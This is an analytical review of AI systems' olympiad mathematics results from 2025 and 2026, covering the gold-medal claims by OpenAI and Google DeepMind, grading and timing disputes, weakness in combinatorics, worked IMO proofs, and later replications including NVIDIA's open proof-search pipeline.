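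## Checking the gold-medal results of 2025

In July 2025, an experimental language model from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Anyone can read and check the proofs, but the conditions that produced them are harder to check because both companies withheld most of the details.

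### What each company disclosed

The table applies the questions from the first section to both results. Alexander Wei led OpenAI's work, and most of the details about it come from his announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), and from Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Most of the details about Google's result come from Luong and Lockhart. In a second post, Willison reports that Google's system also worked without tools or internet access.

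| | OpenAI's experimental model | Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 | 35, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools | None | None |
| Input and output | Official problem statements, proofs in prose | Official problem statements, proofs in prose |
| Training | General-purpose reinforcement learning, selected mathematical data | Reinforcement learning with more problem-solving and theorem-proving data |
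| Extra help | None mentioned | A collection of good solutions, general hints on IMO problems |
| Parallel work | Yes, amount not stated | Yes, amount not stated |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists for each proof | IMO coordinators |
| Published | Proofs | Proofs |
| Not published | Model, prompts, total computation | Model, prompts, total computation |

Some of these entries are ambiguous. Luong and Lockhart don't say whether their system had one 4.5-hour session for all six problems or two sessions, as the students had. They also don't say whether it could consult the collection of solutions during the exam or had only trained on it. Consulting it would have given the system an advantage over the students, who may not bring books. OpenAI had also trained its model on selected mathematics, but its researcher Noam Brown said that the model did not retrieve documents during the exam,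 according to a post in the forum thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025).

On parallel work, Google says only that its system could explore several solutions at once and combine them before answering. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's approach had a "multi-agent component" but declined to go into much detail.

OpenAI also said that its methods were general and that it had done very little work specific to the IMO. Outsiders could not test this because the company did not plan to release a model of that ability for many months. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested that the system might not be an ordinary language model, because its proofs read like someone muttering through an argument, unlike the polished prose of other language models. This is weak evidence, since it is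 at least as plausible that, as Wei said, a small team had not spent much effort on readability. Google's Thang Luong, by contrast, said its model was "very close to the main Gemini model" already on offer, in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

### Who checked the proofs

The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points and said that graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. In a closing-day statement, which a member posted in the forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, the amount of computation, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. He added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or a machine wrote it. Marcus's claim that Google's system ran under the IMO's supervision is hard to reconcile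 with this statement.

Some of the coordinators who marked the students' scripts objected to calling any AI result official. *IMO 2025* describes such claims as misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as going through the whole marking process. It also recounts that employees of one AI company, which it doesn't name, brought laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark proofs on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* makes the same complaint and adds that no formal rules governed AI entries. These are good reasons to want a proper procedure, but they don't show that Google's marks were wrong, and Dolinar endorsed Google's score by name.

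OpenAI hired three former medallists as graders. Each marked every proof independently, and all three had to agree on the final score. Joseph Myers, who took part in the forum discussion, did not think that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had been involved. Graders hired by a company are less convincing than coordinators who have just marked hundreds of students' attempts at the same problems.

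The published proofs make up for much of that weakness. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all six answers to get full marks. Marcus considers both sets of five solutions correct, although he prefers Google's. On Problem 2, a geometry problem, Google's system gave a classical argument, while OpenAI's turned the figure into equations and produced more than 300 lines of algebra. OpenAI considered having ChatGPT make its proofs more readable but posted the originals for transparency. One forum member thought OpenAI's proofs were so hard to read that their score depended on how charitable the grader was.

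### The dispute over timing

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, soon after the students received their medals and before the closing party. Google followed on Monday. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had waited because the IMO's board originally asked all AI companies to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Harmonic, whose Aristotle system had also taken part, said the board had asked it to wait until July 28. Google said it had permission to announce earlier.

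Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to a board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date. The IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean about two months earlier. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody offered it an ordinary-language option.

Myers discussed the matter with the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. With her agreement, he reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt it was rude to announce results before the party. He said the coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week. Google also announced sooner than that, although it had permission. The accounts are compatible, because OpenAI kept to the one request it says it received and was not part of the group that had agreed to wait longer.

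### Tao's caution about format

The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, raised a more basic problem on the social network Mastodon. He argued that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets, and with how its developer reports the results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary by blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the full argument.

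Tao asked readers to imagine a team leader who changes the rules of the exam. The leader might give the students several days for each question, or put them in a time machine that gives them months to work during the 4.5 hours. The leader could also rewrite the questions more conveniently, allow computers and textbooks, let the six students work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader could have each student write a solution and submit only the best one. If all of them failed, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had entered. Under some of these changes, students who might not always reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold.

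Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons of AI systems with each other or with students, unless someone other than the competing teams sets the test conditions. He declined to comment on any result whose developer had not disclosed its method before the contest. Marcus takes this as a rebuke to OpenAI, but Tao added that he was not referring to any single result.

Supporters of the 2025 results can partly answer this by pointing out that both systems read the official questions, worked without tools and kept to the contest's time limit. In 2024, AlphaProof had needed translated problems and two to three days. But the time limit is a weak answer to Tao's time machine, because each system did work in parallel. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares the common practice of generating several solutions and picking the best to students who work separately and submit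 only the strongest answer.

Such selection can raise scores greatly. When Balunovic and colleagues tested released models, each model picked the best of its 32 proofs through a knockout tournament, and the top score was 38%. One of the human graders looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the selection.

Companies that cooperated with the IMO could also have withheld a poor score, because they tested their models privately. The IMO, by contrast, publishes students' scores even when they are zero.

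Mowshowitz accepts these objections but argues that they matter mainly for ranking AI systems against each other. He points out that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao lists, and that a company can run parallel copies of a system in ordinary use as well as in an exam. His argument is persuasive up to a point, since the systems did produce the proofs under some conditions. But outsiders who don't know those conditions cannot tell how much the proofs cost to produce or how often the systems would succeed again.

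### Why a gold medal is an unsteady measure

Both systems scored exactly the gold cut-off of 35 points, so losing one point on any of their five proofs would have meant a silver-medal score. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 26 students scored higher, five of them with full marks. Axios reports that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, but the IMO's results list 72. The higher figure is more likely, since the 26 students above the cut-off and the 45 who tied on it already make 71.

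The gold cut-off depends on how well students do on that year's problems. Epoch AI found that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and that it took five in the other seven.

The 2025 exam was also unusual. Evan Chen, who marked Problem 3, wrote about the exam as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. He usually feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 in 4.5 hours, but this time he wrote a full solution within an hour, so he expected high medal cut-offs. He thinks comparisons between human and computer medals are "more distracting than helpful".

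Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses Chen's difficulty ratings, in which 5 marks an easy olympiad problem and 50 a "brutal" one. The AI systems solved the five problems rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and failed the one rated 50. Only one other IMO exam since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40, harder than any that either gold-standard system solved in 2025, although its combined score with AlphaGeometry 2 reached only the silver standard.

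Epoch AI concluded that the medals were weak evidence of new abilities. In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 USAMO. Epoch AI saw the main advance in reliability, because each system submitted one proof per problem and all five were free of logical gaps. A system that solves each such problem 80% of the time would get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

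One exam can't measure that reliability precisely, though. A system with a 55% chance of solving each problem would still solve all five about 5% of the time. A developer could show much more by running the same system on several new exam papers and publishing every result.

### How released models did on the same paper

The released models that Balunovic and colleagues tested were well behind. The table gives average points over four runs, and two human judges marked each proof. The last row gives the cost of one run through the whole exam, including the 32 attempts at each problem.

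| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Problem 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Problem 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Problem 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Problem 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Problem 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
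| Total | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost | $54 | $108 | $56 | $26 | $132 | $15 |

None of them reached the 19 points needed for bronze. GPT-5 came out in August, after the contest, so the best model that the public could use in July was Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost 22 points behind the two unreleased systems. Grok 4 was the most expensive and among the weakest, partly because many of its first answers gave a result with no explanation. (Its 5.0 points are 11.9% of the total, less than the 21.4% in the comparison with Huang and Yang's pipeline, so the two figures probably come from different runs.)

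The gap was partly one of reliability. Epoch AI rated three of the six problems on the 2025 paper 6 to 7 on its combined difficulty scale. On contest problems in that range, GPT-5 succeeded on a little over two thirds of attempts but solved every problem at least once in four tries. More computation and better checking can turn such occasional successes into a dependable score. Within a week of the contest, Huang and Yang (2025) reported doing this with the public Gemini model in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified their result.

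OpenAI and Google didn't say what their own runs cost. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes guessed, with 80% confidence, that the cost was over $1 million. Without actual figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the 22-point gap came from better models and how much from more computation.

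## Comparing results across algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics

Until 2026, an AI system's chances on an olympiad problem depended heavily on the subject, and combinatorics was usually the weakest.

### How far combinatorics lagged

AlphaProof shows the widest gap between subjects. Hubert and colleagues report that, with test-time reinforcement learning, it solved 75.7% of 74 past IMO problems in number theory, 72.6% of 107 in algebra and only 20.3% of 77 in combinatorics. The standard error of the combinatorics figure is under 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of more than 50 points. Differences in difficulty might explain some of it, because nobody had matched the three groups for difficulty.

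The live papers followed the same pattern. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems missed only Problems 3 and 5, the two combinatorics problems. In 2025 the best systems solved Problem 1, which mixed combinatorics and geometry, and missed only Problem 6. In 2026 the best systems, including the Xiaohongshu model described in Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), solved every problem.

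Luong and colleagues offer a better controlled comparison for models that work in ordinary language. Their IMO-AnswerBench has 100 final-answer problems in each subject, which experts altered to make memorized answers less useful. The number theory and combinatorics sets are almost equally hard by human standards, with 47 and 46 problems at the hardest level and 31 each at the next. The algebra and geometry sets have only 11 each at the hardest level, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for the other two.

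| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Combinatorics | Number theory lead over combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (2025 gold-standard version) | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 9.0 points |
| Grok 4 | 75.5% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (public version) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 77.0% | 49.0% | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 74.3% | 77.1% | 48.0% | 29.1 |
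| o4-mini (high effort) | 71.3% | 78.4% | 75.3% | 46.6% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 74.8% | 71.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.4% | 23.3% | 26.6% | 20.0% | 6.6 |

Twelve of the 13 models tested did worst in combinatorics. Ten of them scored 22 to 30 points higher in number theory than in combinatorics. The exception among the strong models was the gold-standard model, which scored 20 points higher in combinatorics than the public version of Deep Think, but only 1 point higher in number theory and 5 to 7 points higher in the other two subjects. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because each model was tested only once and Google DeepMind had used the benchmark during development.

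Results in the *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) seem to point the other way. Of the ten contest problems with the lowest average scores, six are in algebra and three in number theory. This list is weak evidence about which subjects are harder, however, because a subject with more problems in the set has more chances to appear on it.

By 2026 the difficulty was concentrated in certain kinds of combinatorics. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad combinatorics problems from 2000 to 2025. Half require a specific object, such as a colouring or a tiling, as well as a proof, and a program checks the object. GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 65.4%, or 75.3% when only the best of four attempts counted. Counting and graph theory problems were comparatively easy for the leading models, while problems about whether an object exists and how to build it were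 the hardest.

### A proof by repeated substitution

Problem 6 in 2024 was the hardest on that year's paper, yet AlphaProof solved it. It is an algebra problem about functions f that turn each rational number into a rational number. For every x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. The answer is 2. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x reaches it, because f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 when it isn't.

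The hard part is proving that no function can do better. People usually start by proving general facts about f, beginning with the fact that different inputs give different outputs. Setting x = y turns both equations into f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). Now suppose f(a) = f(b). With x = a and y = b, the first equation becomes a + f(a) = f(a) + b, and the second becomes b + f(b) = a + f(b). Either way, a = b. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0 because different inputs give different outputs. Later steps build on these facts.

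According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, which led to a long case-by-case analysis. Each use leaves two possibilities, so ten uses could leave up to 1,024 combinations, although contradictions quickly eliminate many of them. Lean can check a proof like that as easily as an elegant one. The organisers' guide for markers has seven solutions, and none looks like AlphaProof's.

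Epoch AI doubts that this "grind it out" style represents an important ability, since most mathematicians would expect it to fail on the problems that interest them. That is a fair point about research, but it understates how hard the search was. AlphaProof could substitute infinitely many values and had to find a sequence of them that settled every case.

Substitution isn't always crude, either. In Problem 3 of the 2025 paper, a function f on the positive whole numbers is such that f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Setting a = b = n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ, and substituting primes leads to the rest of the solution. Epoch AI found that the 2025 systems and people solved it in essentially the same way. Both problems have a condition that holds for all values, so every substitution produces a new fact, but many combinatorics problems have no such condition.

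### Tiling the 2025 grid

In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, Matilda places rectangular tiles along the lines of a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Contestants had to find the smallest number of tiles she needs, which is 2112. Only six of the 630 contestants solved the problem. Evan Chen rates it "brutal", a rating he gives to only two other IMO problems since 2000.

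A simple method uses 4048 tiles. In each row, it covers the squares to the left of the uncovered square with one tile and those to the right with another. That would take 4050 tiles, but two rows need only one each, because their uncovered squares are in the first and last columns. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to solve the problem directly, and it answered 4048.

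The other common wrong answer, 3037, comes from small grids. For side lengths n from 2 to 8, the smallest numbers of tiles are 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. The formula (3n − 1)/2, rounded down, fits all seven, and GPT-5 proposed it after a computer search. For n = 2025 it gives 3037, as does a similar formula from Gemini 3 Pro. But the pattern breaks at n = 9, where the formula gives 13 and this arrangement needs only 12. Each letter marks a tile, and each dot an uncovered square:

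```
A A A B B B . C C
A A A . D D D C C
. E E E D D D C C
F E E E D D D . G
F E E E . H H H G
F . I I I H H H G
J J I I I H H H .
J J I I I . K K K
J J . L L L K K K
```

There are four 3 × 3 squares in the middle and eight smaller tiles around the edge. When n = k², the same design uses (k − 1)² squares and 4(k − 1) edge tiles, for a total of k² + 2k − 3 tiles. For n = 2025 = 45², the total is 1936 + 176 = 2112.

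A complete solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. One proof uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. We list the column of the uncovered square in each row, and let a and b be the lengths of the longest increasing and decreasing subsequences, whose entries need not be adjacent in the list. The theorem guarantees that ab ≥ n, so a + b ≥ 2√n. We can then choose at least n + 2√n − 3 squares such that any rectangle containing two of them also contains an uncovered square. No tile can cover two of the chosen squares, so there must be at least as many tiles as chosen squares, which again gives 2112.

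Using AI models with considerable human help, Wu and colleagues obtained both the construction and the lower bound in December 2025. GPT-5 found the construction after they told it to check small cases by computer and then to concentrate on perfect squares, but it could not prove the lower bound. Gemini 3 Pro failed to find the answer but produced a proof strategy once it had the number.

Wu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the models already had the knowledge and lacked only the judgement to apply it. The advice about perfect squares reveals much of the solution, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the full transcript appears to show a person telling Gemini which method of proof to use. When they tested Gemini's method on 100 random arrangements of a 10 × 10 grid, it worked only 98% of the time, whereas a proof has to cover every arrangement. They point out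 that the method matches a published solution by Evan Chen, so the idea is sound, but the test doesn't confirm their version of it.

Access to a solution doesn't seem to have been enough for later models to solve the problem. Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* is dated July 20, 2025, days after the exam, but none of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 solved it.

### Why combinatorics was harder

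One explanation is that combinatorics problems are harder to express in formal languages. The equation in the 2024 algebra problem can be written in Lean almost symbol for symbol. Problem 5 that year was about a snail trying to cross a board with hidden monsters, so a formal version has to define the snail's path, what it learns from each failed attempt and what counts as a strategy. *CombiBench* (2025), a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, reports that almost every IMO-level problem took over three hours to translate, and some took more than eight. *IndiMathBench* (2025) notes that combinatorics and geometry are also under-represented in larger collections of formalized problems.

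Poor automatic translation of combinatorics problems probably held AlphaProof back during training. Its translator got 76.9% of number theory problems right but did far worse in combinatorics, so the prover had fewer accurately translated problems to practise on. Experts translated the test problems by hand, so errors in those translations were not the cause.

But awkward formal statements at most widened an existing gap. The models in IMO-AnswerBench also lagged, even though they read the problems in ordinary language and gave short answers. Epoch AI's researcher ran o4-mini 100 times on a prose version of the snail problem, and it never solved it.

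Geometry was also awkward to state in Lean, but AlphaGeometry avoided that difficulty by using its own specialized language. Olympiad geometry suits this approach because its problems keep using points, lines, circles and angles, and a fixed set of rules covers most of what follows from them. A combinatorics problem may involve a new game or a new kind of arrangement, which makes a similar language much harder to design.

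Applying a closed set of rules is a different skill from picturing shapes. Problem 1 of the 2025 olympiad concerns n lines that together pass through every point in a triangular array with n points on each side. When n is at least 4, one line must run along a side, because the three sides contain 3n − 3 points and n lines that each meet at most two of them would cover at most 2n. Removing that side leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating the step reduces the problem to n = 3. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, while the 2025 systems used paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes their longer arguments to weak spatial intuition.

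A second explanation is that combinatorics has fewer standard methods. *EEFSUVA* (2025), another olympiad benchmark, argues that its problems are deliberately non-algorithmic, so a solver has to create structure rather than recall it. This explanation fits the results for prose models better than the first one does. It also fits the pattern within ComBench, where counting, which has many established techniques, was easier than building unfamiliar objects. The comparison would be stronger if the categories were equally hard for people.

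The third explanation is that many of these problems, like the tiling problem, need both a construction and a matching bound. These appear to be separate skills. In ComBench, the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 was well behind GPT-5.5 on problems that needed only a proof, but it had the best score on construction problems when the best of four attempts counted. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar split on the tiling problem. However, models can score on IMO-AnswerBench without proving a bound, and the gap there was still about 25 points, which suggests that many models had trouble even finding the answer.

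The second and third explanations together account for most of the evidence. They overlap, because a good construction is hard to find mainly when no standard method produces one.

### Creativity and the 2026 problems

Before the 2025 exam, Epoch AI explained the results more broadly by saying that AI systems lacked creativity, which it defined as coming up with something new rather than applying background knowledge. It considered the two combinatorics problems of 2024 good examples of problems that require creativity, because they seemed to have no brute-force solution.

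This explanation is hard to test because people tend to judge creativity after seeing who solved what. If they decide that every problem a machine solves needed only routine work, the explanation can never be wrong. Epoch AI partly avoided this by proposing in advance to compare a machine's proof with the solutions in the organisers' guide, and by naming the kind of problem it expected systems to fail. The 2025 paper was a poor test, though, because the one problem that seemed to require creativity was also by far the hardest, so difficulty alone would have predicted the same result.

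The 2026 paper gave a better one in Problem 3, where two players share a stick of length 1. The first marks up to n points, then the second marks up to n more, and they cut the stick at every mark. They take turns choosing pieces, starting with the first player. The task is to find the largest share the first player can guarantee.

The answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), as Evan Chen shows in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026). The first player divides the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. When n = 1, the pieces are 1/3 and 2/3 of the stick. If the second player then halves the longer piece, all three pieces are equal and the first player takes two of them.

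As in the tiling problem, a solution needs a matching bound. The first player's n + 1 pieces form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one, and each group's total length is between 0 and 1, so two of these totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The second player can cut these two groups into matching pairs and halve the remaining pieces, so the shares differ by no more than that amount. Chen also describes a tempting strategy that fails, in which the second player repeatedly works on the two longest pieces.

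Full marks on this paper mean that a system found both a construction and a bound for a new combinatorics problem, which rules out the claim that such problems were beyond machines. The result is much weaker evidence that AI no longer lags in combinatorics, because it comes from one paper and Chen describes the last step of the bound as a standard argument. Nemotron's failures on Problems 3 and 6 also no longer follow a clear pattern by subject, since Problem 6 that year was a number theory problem about common factors in a sequence of whole numbers.

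## Repeating the result: other developers, open models and the 2026 olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with models that the public could not use. Aristotle and Seed-Prover had similar results that month, with proofs in Lean. By the end of July 2026, a released model had scored full marks on a new olympiad paper, and NVIDIA had reached the gold-medal standard with a system that anyone can download.

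### Repeats on the 2025 paper

The quickest repeats used the same six problems. Huang and Yang reported five complete solutions within a week of the 2025 contest, using Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model, matched that result in November. LLM Stats' *IMO 2025* leaderboard lists a later model, MiniMax M3, at 35 points, as graded by two AI judges.

Solutions to the exam were online by July 20, 2025, so these scores are weaker evidence than the original ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the exam and could not have been trained on it, but Huang and Yang could have consulted the solutions while adjusting their prompts. DeepSeekMath-V2 and MiniMax M3 came out later, and their training data may have included the solutions. None of the three results was officially marked.

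Results on new exams were better evidence. The DeepSeek model worked on the December 2025 Putnam exam, and the Putnam's own graders marked its answers that month. According to Axiom (2026), AxiomProver worked on the same exam and received the problems from an official proctor as each part began. GPT-5.4, a publicly available model, solved nearly all of the USAMO in March 2026.

### The 2026 olympiad in Shanghai

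Students sat the 2026 IMO on July 15 and 16. The Standard reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, the social media company also known as RedNote, said that the rules banned human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. NVIDIA's system worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, as the students did, and official graders marked its proofs.

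This was an improvement on 2025, when a coordinator complained that no formal rules covered AI entries. The time limit still did little to restrict computation, since NVIDIA's system used an average of more than 500 chips throughout each session.

Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 scored the full 42 points. Richard Chen reports that it is the lightest of three related models, that it is still in beta testing, and that the company promised an open release. Huawei also announced 42 points, for its assistant Celia (Xiaoyi in Chinese). *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* says that Celia uses the open-source model openPangu 2.0 Pro. Huawei's score has less support, because only Xiaohongshu reports official grading. NVIDIA's system scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off.

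Neither The Standard nor Richard Chen mentions a 2026 entry from OpenAI or Google, but both articles appeared within days of the contest, so they don't rule one out. OpenAI sponsored the IMO and gave every gold medallist a year of ChatGPT Pro, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*.

### Tests outside the official contest

Evan Chen's solutions to the 2026 paper are dated July 17, so anyone who tested a model after that had to block its access to the web. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 without tools and published the result on July 24. The model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems. Three AI models judged all 24 correct, using marking schemes written by another model. Human experts then read one solution to each problem, chosen in advance by Anthropic, and gave all six full marks.

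Solving every problem in all four attempts is better evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and two of the three AI judges were its own models. It also reran one attempt that had reached the 256,000-token limit, telling the model to think for less time.

The Standard also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Das said on LinkedIn that all four scored the full 42 marks, but The Standard doesn't say who marked the answers. Moonshot's score is the most surprising because its system, Kimi K3, is an open model. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) also reports full marks for Kimi K3, with added software that has the model review and revise its work. Kimi K3 scored only 35 in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by Cline, a company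 that makes coding software.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with stricter marking. An AI model audited each proof, three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits, and a proof with an essential step missing got no points. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 32 points. *Magenta* (2026) counts an IMO solution as complete only if Lean accepts the formal proof and an AI judge finds that this proof covers the whole argument in prose.

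The table lists results on papers that were new to the systems.

| Date | System | Availability | Exam | Score | Graders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Unreleased | 2025 IMO | 35 of 42 | Three former medallists | Willison |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | Unreleased | 2025 IMO | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators | Luong and Lockhart |
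| December 2025 | AxiomProver | Closed | 2025 Putnam | 8 of 12 problems in time | Lean | Axiom |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Public | 2026 USAMO | 95.2% | AI models, with human review | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| July 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | Beta, open release promised | 2026 IMO | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company | The Standard |
| July 2026 | Huawei's Celia | Uses an open model | 2026 IMO | 42 of 42 | Not specified | The Standard |
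| July 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | Open weights | 2026 IMO | 30 of 42 | Official IMO graders | Moshkov and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Public | 2026 IMO | 42 of 42 | AI models, then human experts | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GLM 5.2 with AutoFyn | Open weights | 2026 IMO | 32 of 42 | AI models, with review by medallists | *AutoFyn Technical Report* |

### How long the spread took

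By Huang and Yang's own marking, a publicly available model repeated the first gold scores within a week, on an exam that had already been published. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model, did so on the same exam after four months. It took a year for a publicly available model to repeat the result on a new IMO exam, and also a year for an open-weight one, NVIDIA's system.

A year is an upper limit because the IMO is held annually, so there was no new paper to test models on sooner. GPT-5.4's result on the USAMO suggests that public models had the necessary ability within eight months. Open-weight models were still well behind then. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released a month later, scored 60.7% on the same exam.

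### NVIDIA's open recipe

NVIDIA released the two models it had trained for the contest, along with their training data, the code and the submitted proofs. Both models started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token.

Moshkov and colleagues trained one specialist model by imitation. They took 15,879 hard proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote several proofs of each. When no attempt seemed complete, DeepSeek-V4-Pro revised its work for up to three more rounds. After filtering, the training set had 414,890 examples. About 30% were proofs or revisions and most of the rest were assessments of proofs, so the specialist trained on more examples of checking proofs for errors than of writing them.

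The other specialist also started from the general model and was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the general model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. In each training step, it made 16 attempts at each of 128 problems. The run used nearly 1,100 NVIDIA GB200 chips.

During the contest, the general model and the two specialists worked together on each problem:

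1. Each model wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for a total of 384. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for a counterexample.
2. The two specialists each checked every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks.
3. If no proof passed, the system chose up to 16 of the best and attached the checkers' criticisms. Each model then wrote four revisions of each, for up to 192 new proofs. This could continue until the eighth round.
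4. All three models marked the finalists on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7, with 48 marks for each proof. The system submitted the one with the highest average.

The four proofs that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions. Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue on Problems 3 and 6 after the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it had found a better proof for Problem 6 but not for Problem 3. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 points, without seeing the official marking scheme.

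### Which parts of the method mattered

Epoch AI argued in March 2025 that models such as o3-mini had much of what many olympiad proofs require, and that minor improvements might be enough. NVIDIA's experiments partly support this. Moshkov and colleagues tested their models on 30 problems worth 210 points, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers. The general model, which had no specialist training, scored 162 points with repeated checking and revision. It had an accepted proof for five problems after one round and for 23 after eight.

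Specialist training added less. The imitation-trained model scored 165, the reinforcement-learning model 180, and all three models together 188. Even these gains may be overstated, because Moshkov and colleagues had chosen the 30 problems partly by how the general model did on them, and it had failed to solve a third of them.

Adding a second model helped more than making extra attempts with one. With 128 first-round attempts per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 135, and doubling the attempts raised this to 139. When Moshkov and colleagues instead added 64 attempts by the imitation-trained model, using about the same number of extra tokens, the score rose from 135 to 159 because the two models solved different problems.

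The checking had to be very strict because accepting a bad proof can end the search, while a good proof that fails stays available for revision or submission. On a sample of 300 proofs, requiring all 16 checks to be favourable let through only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 let through 17.0% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. The 1.1% is probably too low, because the three AI graders that decided which proofs were correct shared a blind spot with NVIDIA's own checkers at the IMO.

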